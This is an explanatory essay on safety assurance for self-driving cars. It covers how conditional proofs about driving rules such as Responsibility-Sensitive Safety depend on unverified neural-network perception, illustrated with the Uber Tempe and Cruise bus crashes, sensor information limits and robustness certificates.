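# Assuring automated driving when safety depends on unverified perception

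## What does it mean to call a self-driving car safe provided its perception is correct?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and actuators that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Most of these systems divide the job between perception and a planner. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the lanes and of nearby objects, including their positions and speeds. The planner uses that description to choose the car's motion. Perception depends on neural networks that developers train on large collections of labelled images and laser scans, because nobody knows how to write the rules for distinguishing a pedestrian from a lamp post. The planner works with distances, speeds and braking rates, which engineers can prove theorems about.

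The safety argument tends to split into two questions: is the car's internal model of the world accurate, and are its actions safe given that model? *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) makes this division and considers the second question manageable, because conventional software can check a plan against the model. That leaves the accuracy of the model as the main problem. Answering only the second question gives a conditional guarantee, which means the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. The most important assumption here is that perception has the scene right.

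### One braking decision

Jha and colleagues describe a typical chain from camera to planner. Images go in parallel to an object detector, which finds vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and to a localizer, which works out where the car itself is. A tracker links each detected object to its earlier positions and predicts where it will go. A fusion stage then places everything in one coordinate frame for the planner to use.

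Investigators published the timings of one crash, so it shows the chain in more detail than any ordinary stop. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

The car carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. A radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car doing 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the software used lidar data to relabel her "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle". Whenever an object's class changed, the software disregarded its past positions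 when predicting its path, and an object without a history usually counted as standing still. Once the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" had lasted a moment, the software predicted that the object would travel along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put the object in the car's path, so neither called for braking.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the object was partly in the car's lane, and the planner set a course around it. At 1.2 seconds, the object's predicted path was directly in front of the car. Avoiding a collision now required harder braking than the designers allowed. In such cases, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

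The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

If perception had described the scene correctly, the car would have had plenty of room to stop. According to NTSB figures, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go. The designers had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, ignoring processing delays. Perception was not the only problem, though, because the one-second delay was a rule in the planner. Uber had added it out of concern that perception might report hazards that did not exist.

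A system can also detect an object but perceive it incorrectly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus. The system had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracker followed the front half and ignored the rear.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system, including its specification, is fit for real-world use. Uber's braking delay could have passed verification because it worked as its designers had specified, but the specification itself was flawed. Validation requires testing the system in the real world or in a good imitation of it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulation for driverless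 systems requires manufacturers to validate them through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

Learned perception is hard to verify because there is usually no specification to check it against. A braking controller can be checked against a requirement to stop within a given distance from a given speed. Nobody has an equivalent requirement for a network that maps millions of pixel values to "cyclist, 31 metres". *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, gives the lack of a specification as the reason such components are hard even to test.

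The definition of "safe" that Koopman and Widen trace through the main automotive standards is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This definition allows some risk, and it applies only within the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers intend the system to drive. In Tempe, Uber limited its tests to premapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow. A car without a driver has to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond safely, and Koopman and Widen argue that any adequate definition of safety must include this. Detecting fog, for example, requires perception, so the limits meant to keep the car in conditions its perception can handle partly depend on that perception.

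A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a regulation on 24 June 2026 that takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A conditional guarantee about the planner can serve as one branch of such an argument, but another branch must then support the assumption that perception is correct.

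### The loop with a perfect observer in it

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole car as a loop that repeats at every time step:

next state = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

Here x is the true state, which consists of the car's position and speed, its place in the lane, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The environment e covers lighting, rain, fog and anything else that affects the sensors. Perception h, which includes the sensors and the software that interprets their output, turns x and e into a perceived scene. The planner g turns that scene into steering, throttle and brake commands. The function f describes the physics and gives the next state.

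Suppose the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away in fog and h returns 38. The planner keeps the car's speed constant because 38 metres would be enough. The true gap then shrinks from 30 metres, and the next round starts from the smaller gap. The system is safe if no sequence of such rounds, from any permitted starting state and in any permitted environment, reaches an unsafe state such as a collision.

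Now replace h by a perfect observer h*, which reads the same quantities straight off the true state:

next state = f(x, g(h*(x)))

Counterfactual safety is the property that this second loop is safe. It is counterfactual because no car has h*. The formula no longer contains the environment e, so a proof doesn't have to account for how fog changes an image. This removes most of what makes the real loop hard to analyse and leaves a classical control problem. The usual method is to find a set R of safe states such that, from any state in R, the planner's command leads to another state in R. A car that starts in R then stays there. The proof still depends on f, which includes assumptions about the brakes and about what other drivers may do.

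Researchers often start from this property. Miao and colleagues assume it outright. In their simulations it held in all 54 scenarios, but the same controllers completed only 9 of them safely with learned perception. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) uses a version of the control loop that receives the actual state of the scene to gauge how much perception error the real loop can tolerate. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) takes a controller that keeps a pendulum upright under perfect perception and, because some errors are inevitable, looks for a perception system that avoids the most dangerous ones. According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), however, work on driving policies has usually taken ideal perception for granted. Waymo, the robotaxi company, notes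 in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) that some earlier scenario tests ignored perception performance or modelled it crudely.

"Counterfactual safety" is not a standard term, and the literature on automated driving uses "counterfactual" in other senses. The "counterfactual safety margin" in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) measures how far other road users would have to misbehave before a crash became likely. Counterfactual simulation usually means replaying a recorded event with something changed. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) replays past crashes with an automated car put in, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) replays test drives without the human takeover.

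### What the condition buys

A proof that the car is safe with exactly correct perception, h*, puts no limit on the crash rate of any real car, because measured distances are always off by at least a few centimetres. The proof becomes useful once the planner leaves room for error, for example by staying safe whenever each perceived distance is within a metre of the true one. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper responses, is the best-known source of such planner-side guarantees.

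Let A be the event that perception error stays within the assumed bound for an hour of driving, and C the event of a crash in that hour. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) P(A) + P(C | not A) P(not A)

A perfect proof about the planner makes P(C | A) zero, so the first term vanishes. The proof doesn't constrain P(C | not A), which could be as high as 1. It therefore shows only that P(C) is at most P(not A), meaning the car crashes no more often than its perception leaves the bound.

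Fränzle and Hein (2024) point out in *Safer Than Perception* that human drivers cover considerably more than a million kilometres between injury accidents. At an average of 50 km/h, a million kilometres takes 20,000 hours. For a car to match that record on the strength of the bound alone, its perception can leave its limits no more than about once in 20,000 hours. If perception updates its description of the scene ten times a second, that allows one bad description in 720 million.

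The proof still reduces a question about the entire car to a question about perception, with a definite bound to test against. But P(not A) depends on the planner as well as the perception software, because the planner's actions affect what the cameras see next. A planner that follows more closely or drives faster in rain will produce different scenes. An error rate that engineers measure with one planner therefore may not hold for another.

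There are three ways forward. The direct one is to show that A holds, by collecting enough evidence that P(not A) is small. The car's own data may not help much. Jha and colleagues imagine a perception system that cannot detect red cars. Its model of the world contains no red cars, so it predicts that the sensors will report none, and the sensor reports match that prediction until the car collides with one.

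A developer can also weaken A until someone can show that it holds. Real perception stays within a wider bound more often, but the planner must then be safe over a larger range of wrong inputs. *Refining Perception Contracts* points out that one can always make the set of allowed outputs wide enough to contain the real ones, but a set that is too wide defeats the safety proof. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under software control) starts from the planner instead. It extracts the assumptions that safety requires, then estimates from a network's measured errors how often the network would violate them. The assumption also doesn't need to exclude every error. Jha and colleagues require only a "safely approximate" model, in which any action that looks safe is safe, even if some safe actions look dangerous.

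The remaining option is to accept that A will fail and design the car to tolerate the failure, which lowers P(C | not A). Fränzle and Hein think something like this is unavoidable, because learned perception has error rates orders of magnitude higher than the accident rates society will accept. They are hopeful because many misperceptions don't change the car's decision. For example, a car that must wait at a crossing needs to detect that people are on it, but miscounting them does no harm. If only one in a thousand of the hours with an out-of-bound error ended in a crash, a figure that would itself need justifying, perception could exceed its error bound in one hour out of twenty and the car would still meet the target above.

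## What does a proof about driving rules show when it takes the perceived scene as given?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety starts from the fact that no car on the road can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway with other cars close on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing to prevent the crash, and the only way to rule out such situations is not to drive. The three Mobileye researchers therefore aimed for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause a crash. They based it on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

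RSS began with five common-sense rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. To make these precise, RSS pairs a condition on positions and speeds with a manoeuvre that keeps the car safe. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the theorem behind each pair is that a manoeuvre that starts while the condition holds ends without a collision. People can prove this theorem because it doesn't refer to the inner workings of the car's software.

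### The safe following distance

Take a single lane with a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B and travels v_f²/2B before it stops. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at its maximum rate a, so it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which takes at most another (v_r + aρ)²/2b. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

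d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 15.3 m while responding and 120.1 m while braking from 31 m/s, a total of 135.4 m. The front car can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 56.3 m, so the required gap is about 79 m.

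The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if b is smaller than B, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this assumption crucial. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show that without it, a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are slowing down, even if its stopping point is behind the front car's. If the two braking rates in the example are swapped, the formula gives a required gap of zero, although the rear car needs about 1.9 m. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

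### Proper response and responsibility

A gap shorter than d counts as dangerous and calls for a proper response. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too short. The front car must not brake harder than B.

The proof is an induction over time. The car starts in a safe situation. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the gap has shrunk to the minimum the formula requires, and a proper response from that moment prevents the collision. Afterwards the car is either back at a safe distance or standing still, and the same argument applies again.

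Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if both the sideways distance and the distance ahead are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. A car that has closed in on the one ahead brakes, while a car that has drifted towards its neighbour stops drifting. The rules include priority at junctions, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

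The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. In the paper's example, someone standing on a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, then slow down at the same rate. The car must be able to stay at least 50 cm away from a person who does this. On roads where cars have priority, a driver may assume that people on the pavement will stay there.

A road user is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response.

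### Road users the car cannot see

A car edging out past a building cannot see what is coming. If it had to allow for a hidden vehicle at any conceivable speed, it could never join the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car make "reasonable assumptions". It may assume that hidden vehicles stay within a speed limit, which depends on the road and on who has priority, and that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump out.

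The rules also assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it, and they permit a shorter gap behind it on that basis. But the car in front may be hiding a stationary car and swerve around it at the last moment. In the example above, the car behind would then need 135 m to stop at its assumed braking rate, and it might have little more than 79 m. It must brake, and swerve if it can. The paper accepts that a crash may follow in which neither of the colliding cars is clearly responsible.

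The main result is that no collisions occur if every road user, including human drivers and pedestrians, complies with all these rules. To extend the result to blocked views, the paper argues that when everyone complies, each road user behaves as if it could see all the others. The printed proof of this step considers only views blocked by another road user. Where a building blocks the view, the result must depend on the assumed speed limits.

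### Where perception comes in

The paper's section on driving policy (its term for the planner's decisions) assumes a sensing state that "faithfully represents the world around us without any limitations". A later section proposes redundant sensors and offline testing to make sensing errors rare, but the collision theorem does not account for them.

Suppose the front car in the 79-metre example is really doing 25 m/s, although perception reports 30. It can stop in 39 m, so the required gap is about 96 m. The planner accepts 79 m because it was given the wrong speed. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, the rear car, braking at 4 m/s², hits it at about 12 m/s.

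A margin can compensate for this kind of error. If a developer knows that reported speeds are never more than 5 m/s too high, the planner can subtract 5 m/s from each one and keep the longer gap. Distance errors are simpler, because the planner can add the largest possible error to the gap.

Such a margin doesn't help when perception misses a car. The formula needs the front car's speed, and without a front car there is no required gap to lengthen. RSS checks the automated car against every other vehicle separately, then applies the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. A vehicle missing from the perceived scene adds no limit, so the planner can accelerate towards it while passing every check. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise says that nobody can guarantee compliance with the first rule if perception doesn't detect the vehicle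 ahead.

None of this refutes the theorem, which covers only road users that comply with RSS. Compliance depends on true positions and speeds, so a car that fails to brake for a vehicle it missed has not complied, and under RSS it is responsible for the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their "provably safe" policy could still cause an accident, for reasons that include sensing mistakes, hardware failures and software bugs.

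Proofs about driving rules are more open than most about taking the perceived scene as given. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and labelled each by subject. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance claims, which suggests that many safety results depend on perception without stating it.

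### The machine-checked proof

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) formalised the following-distance rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, two cars repeatedly choose an acceleration and then move according to the equations of motion. If the gap is safe, they may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise they must make the proper response. The model leaves the exact choice open, so one proof covers every controller that stays within the rules.

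The proof relies on a property that every round preserves. If the rear car braked at b and the front car braked at B, the rear car would stop no farther along the road than the front car. From this, Strauss and Mitsch proved that two cars travelling in the same direction do not collide. They used a similar property to prove the result for two cars driving towards each other in one lane.

They also proved that both safe distances are optimal, meaning that if either were any shorter, some permitted behaviour would end in a collision. In the worst case, the distances therefore leave no margin for errors in perception's measurements. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, and they do leave room to spare in ordinary traffic, because front cars seldom brake at their limit.

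Strauss and Mitsch then showed how to derive specific controllers from the model and translate them into Python without losing the safety result. For simplicity, they treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They suggested addressing this with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors.

The model has two cars and one lane. It omits tyre friction, which would have made the equations of motion much harder to reason about, and Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future work. The model also omits pedestrians, hidden vehicles and intersections. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presented the first formal framework for proving control strategies safe at intersections.

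The model also leaves out perception. Its controller reads the same position and speed variables that the equations of motion update, which makes it a planner with the perfect observer h*. Strauss and Mitsch supply monitors, formulas that check whether observed motion still fits the model. In a simulation with a faulty controller, the monitor raised an alarm when the rear car kept accelerating after it should have begun its proper response. On a real road, the monitor would need measurements of the other car, so it could not raise an alarm about a car that perception had missed.

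### From driving rules to a whole car

David Manheim (2024), in the essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, made RSS the centrepiece of a case for a complete car. He was answering critics who consider mathematical proofs of little use for systems that act in the physical world. His argument has three parts:

1. The car runs on verified low-level software. Engineers can already prove that a small operating-system kernel is free of buffer overflows and deadlocks, and they can prove firm limits on how long its tasks take.
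2. Engineers work out reliability figures for the sensors, using known failure rates, error detection and redundancy. From these they derive a low probability of failing to identify a car or a person.
3. Given correct sensor data, the car does only what RSS allows. A neural network may do the driving, provided that a simpler, verified program blocks any output that breaks the rules.

Together, he argued, these would give a system with provably bounded risk.

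One commenter objected that RSS describes an extremely simplified world. A road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread the road layout, or an obstruction may force cars off the road, and real pedestrians don't follow the rules. Manheim had written that RSS-compliant cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were incorrect. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for acts of God. He replied that his claim was that the car would not cause crashes, and that nobody can promise other people won't. He left slippery roads to conventional engineering analysis. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who doubted that any system can be guaranteed to recognise novel situations, suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim amended his title accordingly.

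The commenter's first claim, that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians, is wrong, as the 50-centimetre example shows, but the model does assume that pedestrians behave well. Manheim's reply answers that complaint well, since a standard for careful driving can excuse a car that has no chance of stopping for someone who leaps in front of it.

The reply doesn't address the points about friction and road layout. If a car mistakes ice for dry asphalt and slides into the vehicle ahead, no other road user is at fault. The car kept too short a gap, so it is responsible under the RSS definition, even if every sensor worked properly. The amended sentence is therefore still too strong, unless "sensors" includes everything the car infers about the road. The new title is more accurate.

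Another commenter doubted the blocking program, thinking it would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Hasuo gives some support to this worry. Each RSS rule applies to one type of driving scenario and needs its own proof, and a comprehensive set would take an enormous effort. He suggests using a verified fallback wherever a rule exists and using the unverified controller alone elsewhere. That would protect the car in the scenarios the rules cover, but it falls short of the guarantee in Manheim's third part.

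### The assumptions besides perception

Even with perfect perception of other road users, the RSS guarantee depends on a good deal else.

| Assumption | Can anyone measure or check it? |
|---|---|
| The car can brake at b or harder throughout the stop | Partly. Track tests give a figure, but worn tyres, hot or wet brakes, slopes and bends can reduce it |
| The front car brakes no harder than B | Not for the particular car ahead. Tests can show what typical cars do |
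| b is smaller than B | Yes, once someone has chosen the two values. The extended formula removes the need for it |
| The car responds within ρ | Yes, by timing the chain from sensors to brakes, though some scenes may take longer |
| The car accelerates no faster than a while it responds | Yes, and software can enforce it |
| The car starts in a safe situation | Yes, before it sets off |
| The lanes, routes and priorities in the car's data match the road | Yes, by survey, until the road changes |
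| The equations of motion describe the cars well enough | Partly, by comparing predicted with measured motion |
| Other road users respond properly | Only as a frequency, from traffic observations |
| Hidden road users keep to the assumed speeds, and the front car keeps its distance from whatever it hides | Only as a frequency. The car cannot check the case before it |
| A proved rule covers the situation | For known scenarios. Nobody can list all the others |
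| The software follows the rules | Yes, by proof, if the proof also deals with rounding |
| The hardware works and no act of God intervenes | Failure rates cover the hardware. The rest is an exclusion |

The required gap depends heavily on the braking rates. In the example, it grows from 79 to 119 m if worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but better tyres or brakes may take some beyond that. An unlimited value of B, the front car's braking rate, would cover them all, but the rear car would then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 135 m, which would prevent normal traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. Measurements can inform that choice, but it is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

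The response time includes the time perception takes to detect that the front car is braking. One extra second, the length of the delay Uber had built into its test car, would raise the required gap from 79 to 127 m.

The RSS paper allows different parameters for wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues point out that a single worst-case setting would be impractical, because few people would want to use a car that always kept the gap it needs on an icy hill. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small segments, each with strict limits and its own proof. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has picked the right segment, which requires it to recognise the ice.

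## Can a failure rate for the sensors vouch for what the car perceives?

Manheim's argument for a provably safe car moves from the failure rates of the sensors to a low probability of missing a car or a person. But identifying a pedestrian takes more than working sensors. Their data must contain enough information to distinguish her from an empty road, and the software must interpret the data correctly. For any one encounter,

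P(miss) ≤ P(a sensor fails) + P(the data are insufficient) + P(the software misreads sufficient data)

A hardware failure rate gives only the probability that a sensor fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fails in one encounter in ten million and the software misreads good data in one in ten thousand. Making the sensor a hundred times more reliable would then lower the combined failure rate by only about 0.1%.

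### What a failure rate counts

A lidar manufacturer can define exactly what counts as working. For example, the device might have to measure the distance to a flat target of known reflectivity, 50 metres away, to within three centimetres. Engineers can run a thousand units for a thousand hours, count the ones that drift outside that limit, and calculate the failure rate per hour. The rate measured on the test bench holds reasonably well on the street, because heat, vibration and moisture damage a lidar whatever it is pointing at.

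Interpretation errors depend on what is in front of the car. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so it doesn't fail at random as a bearing does. Its error rate is the share of the images it receives that it gets wrong. That share can change with the city, the season or the route, even though the network stays the same.

Perception also has no equivalent of the flat target at 50 metres. Developers convey what they mean by "pedestrian" through labelled examples, which don't settle borderline cases such as someone crouching to change a tyre or a child dressed as a cardboard robot. A definition in words, such as "a human being on foot", wouldn't settle much either, because it isn't stated in terms of pixels or laser returns. The woman in Tempe was on foot, but she was pushing a bicycle. Uber's software variously labelled her a vehicle, a bicyclist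 and "other", but never a pedestrian, although that label was available.

Industry standards treat the two problems separately. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers systems with incomplete requirements or technical limitations.

### Existence, class and state

Perception can be uncertain about whether an object is there (existence), what kind of object it is (class), and where it is and how it is moving (state). Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each object and a probability to each possible class. A tracker then estimates position and speed, often with a margin of error.

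Each kind of uncertainty affects the planner differently. If perception misses an object, the planner cannot apply its rules to it. An object's class determines which rules and limits apply, since a pedestrian can turn and step sideways in half a second and a lorry cannot. The planner's formulas take the object's state as input.

A lidar's stated accuracy covers only a small part of perception. It gives a bound on the error in the measured distance to whatever reflected the laser pulse. The software still has to work out which reflections belong to the same object, what that object is, and whether it is the same one detected a moment ago.

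### How much the sensor data can reveal

A sensor that is working perfectly may still have too short a range. The lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 metres, according to the NTSB. That was plenty at 45 mph, the maximum speed Uber allowed in its tests. The car in the RSS example, travelling at 30 m/s, needs 135 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. With a 100-metre lidar as its only sensor, it would detect the obstacle 35 metres too late.

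Weather and obstructions reduce the useful range further. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five object detectors on its camera images. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on dry asphalt. The detectors met this requirement comfortably in clear weather with an unobstructed view, and in many of the other scenarios.

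But when a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance even in clear weather, and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. A car that takes a second to respond would be almost at the sign before it began to brake. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence climbed to about 0.68, dropped to 0.55 and then recovered. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

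These distances don't carry over directly to a robotaxi. The five detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, and a robotaxi would also have other sensors and usually a map. The experiment also doesn't show whether the images contained too little information or the detectors used it poorly, though a person might well have recognised the half-hidden sign.

Information theory offers a way to separate the two. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a ceiling on what any controller could achieve with a given sensor, however large its network and however much computing power it has. For a single decision, the ceiling depends on two quantities. R is the best success rate of a controller that ignores the sensor and always takes the same action. I is the mutual information between scene and sensor readings, which measures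 how much the readings reduce uncertainty about the scene. The ceiling is the largest p for which

p log(p/R) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − R)) ≤ I

The left-hand side measures how far a success rate of p is from R. The bound comes from comparing the controller's success rate with what it would be if the readings came from some other, randomly chosen scene. Those readings would be useless, so the success rate could not exceed R. Mutual information measures how much the real pairing of scenes and readings differs from this random one, and that difference limits how much the success rate can change.

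Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right half of a lane, with equal probability. A car that always goes left succeeds half the time. To succeed every time, the car needs sensor readings that carry one bit of information about the obstacle's position. If they carry only 0.14 bits, no software can raise the success rate above about 72%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders. Its depth sensor measured distances along a number of rays, with random errors and occasional misses. With five rays, no controller could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, a limit they calculated with 95% confidence. With 50 rays, a trained network managed about 86%. The five-ray sensor is therefore worse for this task than the 50-ray sensor, whatever software goes with it.

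They mention the dispute over whether cameras alone are enough for a self-driving car, as Tesla maintains, but don't try to settle it. The calculation requires the probability of every possible reading in every possible scene, and nobody has such a model for a camera in city traffic. A low ceiling proves that a sensor is inadequate, but a high one doesn't show that any existing software comes close to it.

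*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* contains a related impossibility result.

The 2026 paper proves that when a safe state and an unsafe state produce nearly the same observations, no rule for admitting actions can reliably tell them apart. Suppose that in dense fog, the probability of any given set of readings differs by at most 0.1 between an empty road and a road with a pedestrian on it. A car that keeps driving 95% of the time when the road is empty will then keep driving at least 85% of the time when the pedestrian is there.

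Safe driving is still possible despite this result. The car can choose an action that is safe in both states, such as slowing to walking pace, or the designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, perhaps by fencing off the road. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) develops a cautious policy for intersections with blocked views. Its safety condition uses only information the car can obtain, and a controller that meets the condition at every step keeps the long-term probability of safety at the desired level. Calculating that probability still requires a model of the traffic the car cannot observe.

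### Certificates for small changes to an image

Some mathematical guarantees apply to the network itself. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network gives the same label to an image and to every version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. A verification program can obtain one by passing ranges of pixel values through the network layer by layer, keeping bounds wide enough to contain every possible result. The certificate holds if the lower bound on the original label's score is higher than the upper bound on any other label's score. Researchers developed these proofs mainly in response to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer.

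The permitted change is usually a few steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Dusk or headlight glare can shift much of an image by 50 steps. If a dark trouser leg moves one pixel sideways against a pale wall, the pixels along its edge may change by 200. Both changes fall outside the certificate, although a person might barely notice the second.

An image of an overturned lorry is even further from any image of an upright one. A car could in principle compute a new certificate for every camera frame. This would show only that similar images get the same label, so a network that consistently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post would pass.

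### Objects nobody anticipated

Dietterich's objection to Manheim concerned objects and situations unlike any in the training data. Standard safety engineering copes well with known hazards, he wrote, but it has traditionally relied on the failure probabilities of components. Extending it to perception requires the car to measure its own uncertainty accurately, so that the controller can act cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considered this problem solved for situations that resemble the training data. The remaining difficulty is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and includes failing to recognise that something is new.

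A novelty detector typically works on the list of numbers into which a network converts each image, called its representation. The detector raises an alarm if the numbers lie far from those of familiar images. This works only if the representation separates new things from known ones. If nothing in training led the network to encode the relevant difference, a new object's numbers can lie close to those of familiar ones. Dietterich believed that nobody can guarantee the separation and concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. In practice, he recommended large, general-purpose vision models, which capture more of the known variation. He saw the same difficulty in predicting movement, because companies keep selling new personal vehicles and their riders' paths vary greatly.

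Manheim accepted the general conclusion and supported research into reasoning about possibilities outside a system's model. But he denied that the conclusion undermined his narrower aim of building cars that don't cause accidents. He compared this to computer security, where programmers can prove that code is free of certain flaws even though an attacker may still trick a person into granting access. He thought that insisting on solving the harder problem first would delay progress on the easier one.

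The analogy doesn't fit well because the person who falls for the trick is outside the code, while recognising road users is part of the car's job. Under RSS, a car is responsible for the crash if it hits an unfamiliar vehicle it should have braked for, so novelty matters for the narrower aim too.

Dietterich's conclusion also goes further than his argument supports, because a car doesn't have to recognise everything it avoids. If it brakes for any solid object in its path, a proof of safety doesn't depend on the object's class. The proof would still have to assume that every such object shows up in the sensor data and that the software doesn't discard it. Designers also want the car to ignore plastic bags and steam, so it would still have to tell harmless objects from dangerous ones.

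### What investigators and recall filings found

In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software misclassified her and lost track of her speed each time the label changed. The planner's assumptions depended on that label. According to the NTSB, the software counted an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

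Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had collected enough data and the original software misinterpreted it. But Uber revised the software with this crash in mind, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle the next unfamiliar case.

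In San Francisco on 23 March 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the articulated bus that Koopman and Widen describe. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car perceived both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late. The software correctly perceived that the bus was there but mispredicted its motion, because it gave more weight to an inference about the hidden section than to the evidence from the visible one.

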